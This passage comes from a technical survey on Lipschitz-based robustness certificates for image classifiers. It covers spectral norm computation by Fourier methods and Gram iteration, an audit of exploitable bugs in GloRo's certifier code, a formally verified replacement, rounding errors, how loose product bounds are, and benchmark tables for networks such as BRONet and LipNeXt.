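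A blurring kernel reaches the upper limit. If a 3-by-3 kernel with one input and one output channel has all nine entries equal to 1/3, the reshaped kernel is a row with Euclidean length 1, so its norm is 1. With wrap-around padding, the convolution triples a constant image, so its norm is 3. For ten such layers, the product of the true norms is 59,049, while the product of the reshaped norms is 1. Multiplying every reshaped norm by $\sqrt n$ is sound, but it overestimates the norm by a factor of 3 for a layer whose kernel has a single non-zero entry, because the two norms are equal there.

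### Exact norms from the Fourier transform

A convolution that wraps around the image edges splits into one small matrix per spatial frequency, as in the orthogonal layers built on Fourier transforms. For an $N$-by-$N$ image, the matrix at frequency $(u,v)$ is

$$D_{u,v} = \sum_{a,b} K_{a,b}\, e^{-2\pi i(au+bv)/N} ,$$

where $K_{a,b}$ is the kernel's matrix of channel weights at offset $(a,b)$. The convolution's norm is exactly the largest singular value among all the $D_{u,v}$. For the blurring kernel, the largest is at frequency zero, where the nine entries add up to 3. Delattre and colleagues credit this method to Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2019), who computed a full singular value decomposition for each frequency.

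Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it, so the wrap-around norm is no longer exact and can be too small. On a row of three pixels, the kernel $(-1, 1, -1)$ has norm 2 with wrap-around but 2.41 with zero padding. Computing the wrap-around norm for a larger image of side $N+k-1$ gives a valid upper bound, which is 2.62 in this example. The bound holds because a zero-padded convolution gives the same output as surrounding the image with enough zeros, applying the wrap-around convolution and cropping the result. Neither the extra zeros nor the cropping can lengthen a vector. Strides need no extra treatment, because skipping outputs cannot increase the norm.

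A layer can also store its Fourier coefficients as the weights. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026) do this in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* and read each layer's norm directly from the coefficients. But they describe the resulting certificates as diagnostics, "not robustness guarantees", which is a sensible label for any bound computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic without analyzing the rounding errors.

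### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues introduced a method that approaches the norm from above. It starts with $G_0 = W$ and repeatedly computes

$$G_{t+1} = G_t^\top G_t .$$

Each round squares every singular value, so the largest soon dominates the rest. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values and can never be smaller than the largest one. Undoing the $t$ squarings therefore gives an upper bound after any number of rounds:

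$$\|W\|_2 \le \|G_t\|_F^{1/2^t} = \Bigl(\sum_i \sigma_i^{2^{t+1}}\Bigr)^{1/2^{t+1}} .$$

For diag(2, 1), the Gram iteration bound is 2.236 before any rounds, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two. Stopping early makes the certified radius too small but never too large. The iteration converged fully in fewer than 15 rounds on all 100 random matrices.

The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal, as in the orthogonal layers that certified networks often use. With 64 equal singular values, it is 6.7% too high after five rounds and 0.2% too high after ten. Over 20 such layers, the product of the bounds would be 3.7 times too large after five rounds and 4% too large after ten. The extra rounds are therefore worth the computation, even if five might be enough for a single layer.

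The numbers can also grow too large for single precision. For example, a singular value of 2 becomes $2^{128}$ after seven rounds. The algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm in every round, keeps track of the factors and multiplies them back in at the end to preserve the guarantee.

For a convolution with wrap-around, Gram iteration runs on all the frequency matrices at once and takes the largest result. Delattre and colleagues compared this with other methods on networks trained on ImageNet, using 100 rounds of power iteration on each zero-padded convolution as the reference. The table shows each method's bound for the whole network divided by the reference, with the total computing time in brackets. The last column shows a method by Singla and colleagues (2021), which uses power iteration to estimate four bounds from reshaped kernels and takes the smallest.

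| Network | Gram iteration | Exact Fourier method | Four reshaped kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.14 (0.10 s) | 1.14 (525 s) | 23.9 (0.47 s) |
| ResNet18 | 1.47 (0.04 s) | 1.47 (185 s) | 87.9 (0.50 s) |
| ResNet152 | 1.92 (0.26 s) | 1.92 (725 s) | 83,900 (2.05 s) |

Gram iteration matches the exact method and takes a few thousandths of the time or less. The excess over the reference, about 2% per layer over 20 layers for ResNet18, probably comes mostly from the difference in padding. The four-kernel method is much looser on whole networks, yet it can be unsound. For one ResNet18 layer it gave 2.03, while the reference, a power-iteration estimate and therefore a lower bound on the true norm, was 2.05.

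The exact method takes 185 seconds, which is acceptable for a single computation after training but too slow for every training step. Training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with it would have taken about 6,750 seconds per epoch, compared with 32 seconds with Gram iteration and 11 with no norm computation.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to zero padding. This version convolves the kernel with itself in each round, so it doesn't need the Fourier transform or the image size. It gives an upper bound on the zero-padded layer's norm that converges to the true value. A kernel of side 3 grows to 5, 9, 17 and 33 over four rounds, so the later rounds take more computation.

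### Merging a convolution with its batch normalization

Let $m_i$ be the fixed number by which batch normalization multiplies channel $i$ after training. Multiplying the convolution's norm by the largest $|m_i|$ gives a sound bound on the norm of the two layers combined, but the bound is often loose because the convolution may stretch one channel most while batch normalization stretches another most.

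For example, suppose a convolution multiplies its two channels by 2 and 0.5, and the batch normalization that follows multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. Together the layers return every input unchanged, so their composition has norm 1.

Merging the two is simple:

1. Put the network in evaluation mode, so that it uses the stored variances.
2. Multiply every kernel weight that feeds output channel $i$ by $m_i$.
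3. Compute the norm of this new convolution with any of the methods above.

The offsets in both layers do not affect the norm. The two layers can be merged only if batch normalization directly follows the convolution, with no activation or addition in between. The deployed network must also use the stored variances. If it recomputes them from each batch, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, and the certificate no longer applies.

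Tsuzuku and colleagues found that when power iteration is run on a batch normalization layer alone, the vector can settle on a single channel and stay there, even if training later makes another channel's multiplier larger. They fix this by adding a little noise to the vector at every step.

### An audit of GloRo's code

A correct formula can still give false certificates if the code has a mistake. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the reference implementation of GloRo that an attacker could exploit.

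The most damaging one is in the power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero when it normalizes the vector, the code adds $10^{-9}$ to the vector's length. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but if the weights are small, the vector can be shorter than $10^{-9}$, and the division then leaves its length below 1. In a toy network whose first layer has a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the code estimated the layer's norm as $9.43\times10^{-6}$, about 6% too low.

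Tobler and colleagues showed how far this can go with an ordinary MNIST network, trained without any defence to 98.45% clean accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last layer. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but after enough repetitions the code's estimate of the norm collapses. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified, so the network's accuracy under attack was at most about 13%. Someone could publish such a network as robust, and a user who checked it with GloRo's code would believe the claim.

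The code also mishandled ties. To compute the score of ⊥, it should have left out the predicted class and taken the largest adjusted score among the others. Instead, it left out every class whose score equalled the highest one. If all the scores were equal, no class remained, so ⊥ got a score of minus infinity and the code certified the input at any radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to search for an input whose scores are all zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

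The remaining flaw comes from rounding. With weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the smallest normal single-precision number, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. Their certifier uses the tighter formula for the last layer, with a separate Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes. It distinguishes classes by position instead of by score, so it handles ties correctly.

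The certifier computes the layer norms by Gram iteration, using exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Repeated squaring would make these fractions very long, so the certifier truncates each matrix entry to 16 decimal places in every round. If $M$ is the exact matrix, $T$ the truncated one and $E = M-T$, then $\|M\|_2 \le \|T\|_2+\|E\|_2$. The certifier adds a bound on $\|E\|_2$ in each round, so the final number remains an upper bound. It also needs square roots that are never too small. To compute $\sqrt x$, it starts with a guess $r$ that is too high and repeatedly replaces it with $(r+x/r)/2$, which never falls below the true root.

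They tested the certifier on networks they trained with GloRo's method. The table compares its certified accuracy with that of GloRo's code on the same networks.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Verified certifier | GloRo's code | Time to compute the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
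| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The differences are tiny, and some of the 0.22-point gap on CIFAR-10 may arise because the verified bound is slightly too high. So the flaws probably did little to inflate GloRo's results on honestly trained networks. They matter when someone has an incentive to craft the weights or the inputs. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety- and security-critical uses. Once the norms are available, certifying one prediction takes about 8 milliseconds.

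The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, although biases would be easy to add. It assumes a few standard facts about matrix norms instead of proving them in Dafny. Its most important limitation is that it treats the network as if it computed with real numbers, while a deployed network rounds at every step.

### Rounding errors in the network itself

Tobler and colleagues leave this gap open and cite work by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) on floating-point attacks against certified robustness. Such attacks are possible on a linear classifier, for example, because its certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so an attacker can move an input almost that far without leaving the certified region. Close to the boundary, the top class's true lead is smaller than the rounding error in the scores, so the computer may report a different class.

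A bound on the rounding error would fix this. Suppose rounding can change the computed lead of one class over another by at most $e$ at any input. The computed margin $M$ may be too large by $e$, and the lead at the altered input may come out too small by $e$, so the prediction is safe for

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M-2e}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

In single precision $e$ is usually tiny, but it can matter in low-precision formats. bfloat16 keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, with all 3,072 values near 0.5, has length 27.7, and orthogonal layers preserve that length. Rounding every entry once can move the vector by up to 0.11, while a network with $L = 1$ needs a margin of only 0.2 to certify an image at radius 36/255. With $M = 0.3$, an error of $e = 0.05$ reduces the certified radius from 0.212 to 0.141. Real rounding errors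 mostly cancel out, but a certificate has to hold in the worst case.

Hu and colleagues trained *LipNeXt* in bfloat16, which raises the same question about the weights. Their optimizer resets every singular value to 1 once per epoch, but storing the result in low precision introduces new errors. A 32-block *LipNeXt* multiplies by an orthogonal matrix three times per block, or 96 times. If rounding left each matrix with a norm of 1.001, the product of the norms would be 1.10, and assuming $L = 1$ would overstate every radius by 10%. It is safer to measure the norms of the stored weights in double precision and run the certified predictions in at least single precision.

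### Checklist before reporting a certificate

1. Compute every norm again after training, with a method that bounds it from above. If the norms come from a singular value decomposition in double precision, add a small allowance for rounding.
2. Match the padding, stride and image size of the deployed network. For convolutions, don't use the norm of the reshaped kernel without the factor $\sqrt n$.
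3. Include every operation between the raw image and the scores. Dividing pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a common first step, multiplies distances by 4, so leaving it out makes every radius four times too large.
4. Halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next, adjusting any biases so that the predictions stay the same, and repeat this many times. If the certified accuracy changes noticeably, the norm computation is wrong.
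5. Feed the certification code a set of equal scores. The radius must be zero.
6. Attack the certified images at their certified radius, using the deployed network at its deployed precision. A single success disproves the certificate.
7. Compare certified accuracy with attacked accuracy on the same images at the same radius. Certified accuracy must never be the higher of the two.

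## Does training make the product bound less loose?

A sound product bound can be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. The ratio between them, called the looseness, divides every certified radius, so a bound ten times too large gives a tenth of the radius that the true constant would support. Small networks with ordinary training have estimated ratios from about 40 to about 60,000. Training with LMT or GloRo has brought the ratio down to between 1.2 and 2.1 on networks of similar size.

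### Layers that stretch different directions

Suppose a linear network's first layer is diag(3, 1) and its second is diag(1, 2). The layers have norms 3 and 2, so the product bound is 6. The whole network is diag(3, 2), whose norm is 3. The bound is twice the true Lipschitz constant because the first layer triples one coordinate and the second doubles the other, so no input direction gets the full stretch of both.

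How much two layers lose depends on the angle between two directions. Let $u_1$ be the direction in which the first layer's most-stretched input comes out, let $v_2$ be the direction that the second layer stretches most, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. That input leaves the first layer with length $\|W_1\|_2$ along $u_1$, and the second layer then multiplies its length by at least $\|W_2\|_2|\cos\theta|$. So

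$$\|W_2W_1\|_2 \ge |\cos\theta|\,\|W_1\|_2\|W_2\|_2 ,$$

and the looseness is at most $1/|\cos\theta|$. An angle of 25 degrees costs at most 10%.

At 90 degrees, as in the example, this inequality does not limit the looseness, but the other singular values do. A square layer multiplies the length of any vector by at least its smallest singular value, so the looseness of two square layers is at most the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in either layer. For diag(1, 2) that ratio is 2, which equals the looseness in the example. A layer whose singular values are nearly equal can add little looseness, whatever the neighbouring layers are, and orthogonal layers add none.

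Orthogonality gives weaker protection when the layers are not square. Luo and colleagues point out that a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 and more columns than rows preserves the length of some inputs but sends others to zero. A chain that widens and then narrows can therefore send every input to zero. For example, if one layer maps $x$ to $(x, 0)$ and the next returns the second coordinate, both have norm 1 but the output is always 0. This cannot happen in a chain of such layers whose width never increases, because their product also has perpendicular rows of length 1.

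Small overestimates multiply across layers. If the product bound overestimates by 10% at each of the 19 junctions in a 20-layer network, it is 6.1 times too large overall.

### Activations and residual sums

At a given input, a ReLU network acts as the matrix

$$W_K D_{K-1} W_{K-1}\cdots D_1 W_1 ,$$

where each $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. To reach the product bound, some input must activate all the units that carry the most-stretched direction, at every layer, and the next layer must then stretch that direction most.

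The ReLU version of $|x|$ can't do this, which is why its bound is 2 instead of 1. Its two hidden units have input weights 1 and −1, so they are never active together, and ReLU discards half of the squared length at every input. This loosens the bound by a factor of √2. The remaining signal lies 45 degrees from the direction that the last layer stretches most, which loosens the bound by another factor of √2. Activations that only reorder values or change their signs preserve the signal's length.

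Residual connections also loosen the bound, because adding the two branches' Lipschitz constants ignores any cancellation between the branches. For a convex potential layer the sum is 3, although the layer's true constant is at most 1.

### Why rescaling alone changes nothing

Dividing each layer by its norm brings the product bound down to 1 but can leave it just as loose. In the example, the layers become diag(1, 1/3) and diag(1/2, 1). Their product is diag(1/2, 1/3), which has norm 1/2, so the bound is still twice the true constant.

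In any chain of linear and ReLU layers, multiplying the weights of layer $k$ by a positive number $a_k$, with the biases adjusted to match, multiplies both the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant by $a_k$. Their ratio stays the same, so a product bound of 1 can be as loose as a bound of a million. Spectral normalization makes the bound less loose only if the optimizer then changes the normalized weights in ways other than rescaling them.

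Rescaling hidden units separately can help, however. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. In the example, the first unit's incoming weight of 3 and outgoing weight of 1 can both become √3, and the second unit's weights of 1 and 2 can both become √2. Each layer is then diag(√3, √2), and the product bound is 3, which is exact because both layers now stretch the same coordinate most.

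A linear network can always reach an exact bound in this way if its hidden layers are wide enough. If the overall matrix has singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the first layer can be $S^{1/2}V^\top$ and the second $US^{1/2}$. ReLU rules out most such changes, because rotating the hidden units changes which ones are active. The bound can therefore stay loose. For the ReLU version of $|x|$, no choice of weights brings it below 2, which is twice the true Lipschitz constant.

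### Measuring looseness from below

Computing a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so researchers estimate it from below. Luo and colleagues note that for a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain, the constant equals the largest gradient norm over all inputs. With several outputs, the spectral norm of the Jacobian replaces the gradient norm. The norm at any single input is therefore a lower bound on the constant. A search usually starts from an image and changes it step by step to make the norm as large as possible.

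Dividing the product bound by the steepest slope found gives an estimate of the bound's looseness that is either exact or too high. For example, if the product bound is 100, the true Lipschitz constant is 50 and the steepest slope found is 25, the estimate is 4 but the actual looseness is 2.

The true Lipschitz constant lies between the product bound and the lower bound found by search. The ratio of the two bounds can therefore overstate the product bound's looseness, but by no more than a factor of the ratio itself. A ratio of 1.4 is accurate to within a factor of 1.4. A ratio of 10,000 may come mostly from a loose product bound, mostly from a poor search, or from a mixture, so the large ratios on ordinary networks are only upper limits on the looseness.

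Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tested the search for the steepest slope on a problem small enough to check. They trained a fully connected ReLU network to separate three classes of points in a 10-by-10 square. The steepest slope at any training point was 135.8, and sampling a million points across the square raised it to 144.2. The product of the layer norms was 389.1, about 2.7 times the steepest slope found in the square and 2.9 times the steepest at a training point. The steepest places lay along the decision boundary, close to training points.

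Nobody can sample the space of images that densely. For an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh instead took the 1,000 training images where the slope was steepest and blended them into a million mixtures. The slopes at the mixtures were larger, but by less than a factor of 2. This is decent evidence that slopes at training images are a good guide to slopes near real images. We can infer little from it about inputs that resemble no image, which also count towards the global constant.

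### LMT on handwritten digits

Tsuzuku and colleagues split the distance between a certificate and a successful attack into three parts. For an image with margin $M$, let $L_{\text{global}}$ be the true Lipschitz constant and $L_{\text{local}}$ the largest slope near the image. Then, leaving aside the constant factor that depends on the form of the certificate,

$$\frac{M}{L} \le \frac{M}{L_{\text{global}}} \le \frac{M}{L_{\text{local}}} \le \text{distance to the nearest adversarial example} .$$

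Each inequality is loose by some factor. They estimated both constants from the largest gradients they could find, and the last distance with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. They did this on MNIST for the same small convolutional network, trained both in the ordinary way and with LMT.

| Gap | Ordinary training | LMT |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound against the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
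| Global constant against the local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local certificate against the attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

The three gaps for the ordinary network multiply to about 82, consistent with the roughly 80-fold gap between its median certified radius and the median attack distance. For the LMT network they multiply to 1.67, close to the median overall gap of 1.72 that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured directly. The LMT network's median certified radius was 1.02, compared with 0.012 under ordinary training. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of length 1, so for more than half of the test images, no change to a single pixel can alter the LMT network's prediction.

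The certified radius grew by a factor of 85, mostly because the estimated looseness of the product bound fell by a factor of 28. The other two gaps together narrowed by a factor of about 1.8, and the attack also had to move images about 1.8 times as far.

The first two gaps depend on how well the gradient search worked. If it missed steep places far from the images, the ordinary network's true global constant is higher than estimated, so the first gap is smaller than 39.9 and the second is larger than 1.13 by the same factor. The total of 82 does not depend on the search, though it would shrink if DeepFool missed closer adversarial examples. For the LMT network, the first gap cannot be overstated by more than a factor of 1.42.

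An exact Lipschitz constant would not close the distance entirely either, because the third gap was more than 2.4 for a version of the network that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained on attacked images. Adversarial training can make a network harder to fool without making its slope a good guide to how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

### GloRo on three datasets

For larger networks, the table gives Leino and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the global constant, which are the product bound and the steepest slope found anywhere. It also gives their estimate of the average local constant, based on the steepest slope found within the test radius of each test image.

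| Dataset and training | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Average local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, GloRo | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 12,000,000 | 1,100 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10, GloRo | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GloRo | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

For the GloRo networks, the steepest slope found is 83% of the product bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny ImageNet. The bound is therefore loose by a factor of at most 1.2, 1.4 and 2.1, respectively. For the ordinary networks, the corresponding estimates are about 390, 11,000 and 61,000.

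On CIFAR-10, GloRo training lowered the product bound by a factor of about 760,000, the steepest slope found by a factor of 100, and the ratio of the bound to the slope by a factor of about 7,600. The slope fell partly because the scores became smaller, which changes neither the predictions nor the certificates. Smaller scores cannot explain the fall in the ratio, because rescaling a layer leaves the ratio unchanged.

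The GloRo networks used MinMax activations and the ordinary ones used ReLU, so some of the improvement may come from MinMax, which discards nothing, rather than from the training. The LMT result on MNIST suggests that this is not the main cause, because the estimated looseness still fell from 39.9 to 1.42 with the same architecture.

Leino and colleagues also estimated how much a tighter bound would help. Using 11.0 instead of 15.8 in the CIFAR-10 certificate would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. That certificate would not be valid, because 11.0 is only a lower bound on the constant, so even the exact global constant could certify at most 64% for this network with the same form of certificate. The network's accuracy under attack was 69.2%, so looseness accounts for at most about half of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy.

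Bounds that hold only near one image could be tighter than the product bound. As the last column of the table shows, the average local slope is 35% of the product bound on MNIST but only 6% on Tiny ImageNet.

### Ordinary training on large networks

For networks without any limit on their norms, the gap becomes very large at larger sizes. Khromov and Singh computed the product bound and the steepest slope over 200,000 training images for ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. The two differed by a factor of about $10^{40}$, an average of about 6.3 per layer. The product bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training began. Using training images instead of a proper search may have made the lower bound a few times too small, but even a thousandfold error would leave a gap of about $10^{37}$.

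They also trained a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses attention to combine them. They report only a lower bound for it, because standard attention multiplies functions of the input together and has no finite global Lipschitz constant. A transformer therefore needs a different kind of attention to have a product bound.

It is less clear whether ordinary training makes the bound looser. Khromov and Singh trained two fully connected networks, with layers of 256 and 65,536 units, on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on the MNIST digits. They write that the upper and lower bounds start at similar values and quickly drift apart, but their reported growth factors do not fit this description. For the narrow network, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold, which leaves the ratio of upper to lower bound almost unchanged. For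 the wide one, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold, so the ratio would have fallen. By either account, training makes the networks much steeper, but the experiment does not settle whether the bound becomes looser.

Width has a clearer effect on steepness. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, both bounds rose until the network was just large enough to fit all its training images, then fell as it became wider. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found the same peak in the upper bound for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for residual networks on CIFAR-10. So large networks become smoother as they widen, without any penalty on their norms. But when both bounds rise and fall together, their ratio may hardly change, and a wide ordinary network can be fairly smooth and still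 have a useless certificate.

### When gradient descent lines the layers up

Ordinary training is known to remove the looseness entirely in one simple setting. In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) studied networks with no activations and one output, trained on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. They proved that each layer ends up stretching essentially one direction, which matches the direction of the previous layer's output.

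Most of the proof rests on a quantity that training leaves unchanged. With very small steps, the matrix

$$W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1} - W_k W_k^\top$$

keeps its initial value for every pair of neighbouring layers. This follows from the chain rule, because $W_{k+1}^\top$ times the gradient for layer $k+1$ equals the gradient for layer $k$ times $W_k^\top$. The rates of change of the two terms are therefore equal.

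On separable data, the loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights grow without limit. The initial difference between $W_{k+1}^\top W_{k+1}$ and $W_kW_k^\top$ then becomes negligible by comparison. The eigenvectors of the first matrix are the input directions that layer $k+1$ stretches, and those of the second are the output directions of layer $k$. These directions must therefore nearly match, as must the two layers' singular values. The last layer is a single row and so has rank one, which makes every earlier layer nearly rank one too.

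If $\theta_k$ is the angle between the output direction of layer $k$ and the direction that layer $k+1$ stretches most, the result takes the form

$$\cos^2\theta_k \ge 1-\frac{C}{\|W_{k+1}\|_2^2} ,$$

where $C$ depends only on the initial weights. With $C = 3$, a layer norm of 2 guarantees only $\cos^2\theta_k \ge 0.25$, but a norm of 10 guarantees 0.97. The looseness approaches 1 as training continues.

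For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky also proved that, under a mild condition on the data, the network approaches the linear classifier with the largest margin. Once the layers line up, the certificate is exact, so ordinary training would make the smallest certified radius among the training images as large as any linear classifier could make it.

This result does not carry over to practical networks. With ReLU activations, earlier work that Ji and Telgarsky cite shows that gradient flow preserves only the differences between the layers' squared Frobenius norms. This keeps the layers balanced in size but does not by itself make their directions match. Their proof also gives no rate of convergence, and for ordinary gradient descent it needs step sizes that shrink as the weights grow.

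They looked for the effect in AlexNet, a convolutional network with ReLU and max-pooling, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of its three fully connected layers they recorded the spectral norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a layer that stretches only one direction. The ratios were well above their lowest possible values, between 0.016 and 0.32 depending on the layer's shape. This shows that a few directions dominate each layer, but not that neighbouring layers agree on which ones. If they disagree, such layers give some of the loosest bounds possible, because each layer passes on little of what the previous one amplified. The looseness ratios of hundreds and thousands for ordinary networks are a better guide to what happens in practice.

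### Depth and dataset

For Leino and colleagues' networks, the product bound gets looser from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet under both kinds of training. The networks also get deeper in that order, with 7, 8 and 10 weight layers. Taking the nth root of each ratio, where n is the number of weight layers, gives an average factor per layer.

| Dataset | Weight layers | Ordinary: total | Ordinary: per layer | GloRo: total | GloRo: per layer |
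|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 390 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 11,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 61,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.08 |

The factor per layer grows in the GloRo networks, so depth alone doesn't explain the rise. The MNIST network trained with a target radius of 1.58, 11 times the target on the other two datasets, and a larger target pushes the product bound down harder during training. Image size also differs, from 784 values on MNIST to 12,288 on Tiny ImageNet, and the steepest point is harder to find with larger inputs. Some of the extra looseness on Tiny ImageNet may therefore be estimation error. Three networks are too few to separate these causes.

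Still, the total looseness matters for deeper networks. If a factor of 1.08 per layer held at 50 layers, the product bound would be more than 40 times too large, and too loose to give a useful certificate. This is a rough extrapolation from one small network.

Tsuzuku and colleagues' 16-layer SVHN network fits this concern. After LMT it still classified more than half of the images correctly under attacks of size 0.5, so the median attack distance was at least 17 times the median certified radius of 0.029. The ratio for the small MNIST network was 1.72. The two networks are hard to compare because the target radius on SVHN was very small, the bound uses the addition rule for residual connections, and the attack may have missed closer adversarial examples. Still, the SVHN result shows that LMT does not bring the bound close to exact on every network.

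Orthogonal layers can keep the product bound from getting looser with depth. When the layers are square and orthogonal and the activations are MinMax, each of them preserves the gradient's norm, so the bound is exact at any depth. In practice the bound may be slightly loose, because the layers are only nearly orthogonal and some architectures widen and then narrow.

Even an exact Lipschitz constant leaves some slack in the certificate. The function $|x|+0.1$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At $x=0$ its value is 0.1, and a certificate based on that constant guarantees only that the sign does not change within a distance of 0.1, although the sign never changes at all. The constant limits how fast a function can fall, but from most inputs the function does not fall that fast all the way to the boundary.

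Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, found the same kind of slack in networks with built-in Lipschitz limits. These networks label every pixel of a street scene, so one change to the image can affect many predictions. The certificate gives each pixel its own radius and assumes that an attacker flips the pixels with the smallest radii first, as long as the sum of their squared radii stays within the square of the attack size. In a 1,024-by-1,024 image where every pixel has a radius of 0.1, a change of length 1 can flip at most 100 of the million pixels. Massena and colleagues note that this certificate is pessimistic even when the Lipschitz constant is valid, because it allows for any change in the scores of the permitted length, including many that no change to the image can produce.

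### A tighter bound or a smoother function

Training could reduce looseness in two ways. It could lower the product of the layer norms while keeping much the same function, as when the example's two layers became diag(√3, √2). Or it could lead to a different function for which the product bound can be tight.

The gradient of a certified loss can both tighten the product bound and make the function less steep. The term for $L$ lowers the largest singular value of each layer, and the term for the margin opposes this only if the scores of the training images depend on the direction involved. Training therefore starts by reducing the stretching along directions that a layer stretches most but the next layer ignores, which tightens the bound and barely changes the predictions. Once a layer's largest singular values are about equal, lowering the norm further means lowering several of them together,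 and training then has to make the function less steep.

The second kind of change was unavoidable in the networks that Leino and colleagues measured. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a slope of at least 1,100 somewhere, so no rewriting of its weights could give a valid global constant below that. With that constant, certifying an image at 36/255 would take a margin of more than 150, far above the 10.2 of the ordinary ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted. GloRo had to change the function to certify anything, and the drop in clean accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0% suggests that it did.

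Lowering the steepest slope alone would not have been enough either. If GloRo had lowered it by a factor of 100 but left the looseness at 11,000, the product bound would have been about 120,000 instead of 15.8, and no image could have been certified at a useful radius.

Leino and colleagues' theorem about well-separated images implies that some classifier with a single global Lipschitz constant can certify whatever a network certifies with local constants. The classifier in their proof is equally steep everywhere, so its local and global constants agree. They argue that training with a global bound pushes a network toward this uniform steepness, because unnecessary steepness anywhere, even far from the images, raises the penalty on all of them.

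The measurements support this only in part. On MNIST, the average local slope under GloRo was 42% of the steepest slope found anywhere, compared with 12% under ordinary training. This share rose from 9% to 34% on CIFAR-10, but only from 11% to 14% on Tiny ImageNet.

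## How much certified accuracy these methods deliver

The best networks with a deterministic ℓ2 certificate now reach about 73% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 when trained only on the original images, and about 82% when also trained on generated ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the best figure is 41%. Nearly all the best results come from BRONet, introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and LipNeXt, a design by Hu and colleagues with up to two billion parameters.

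The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at each radius, in percent. The generated images come from diffusion models. A dash means the papers give no figure.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
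| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 | – |
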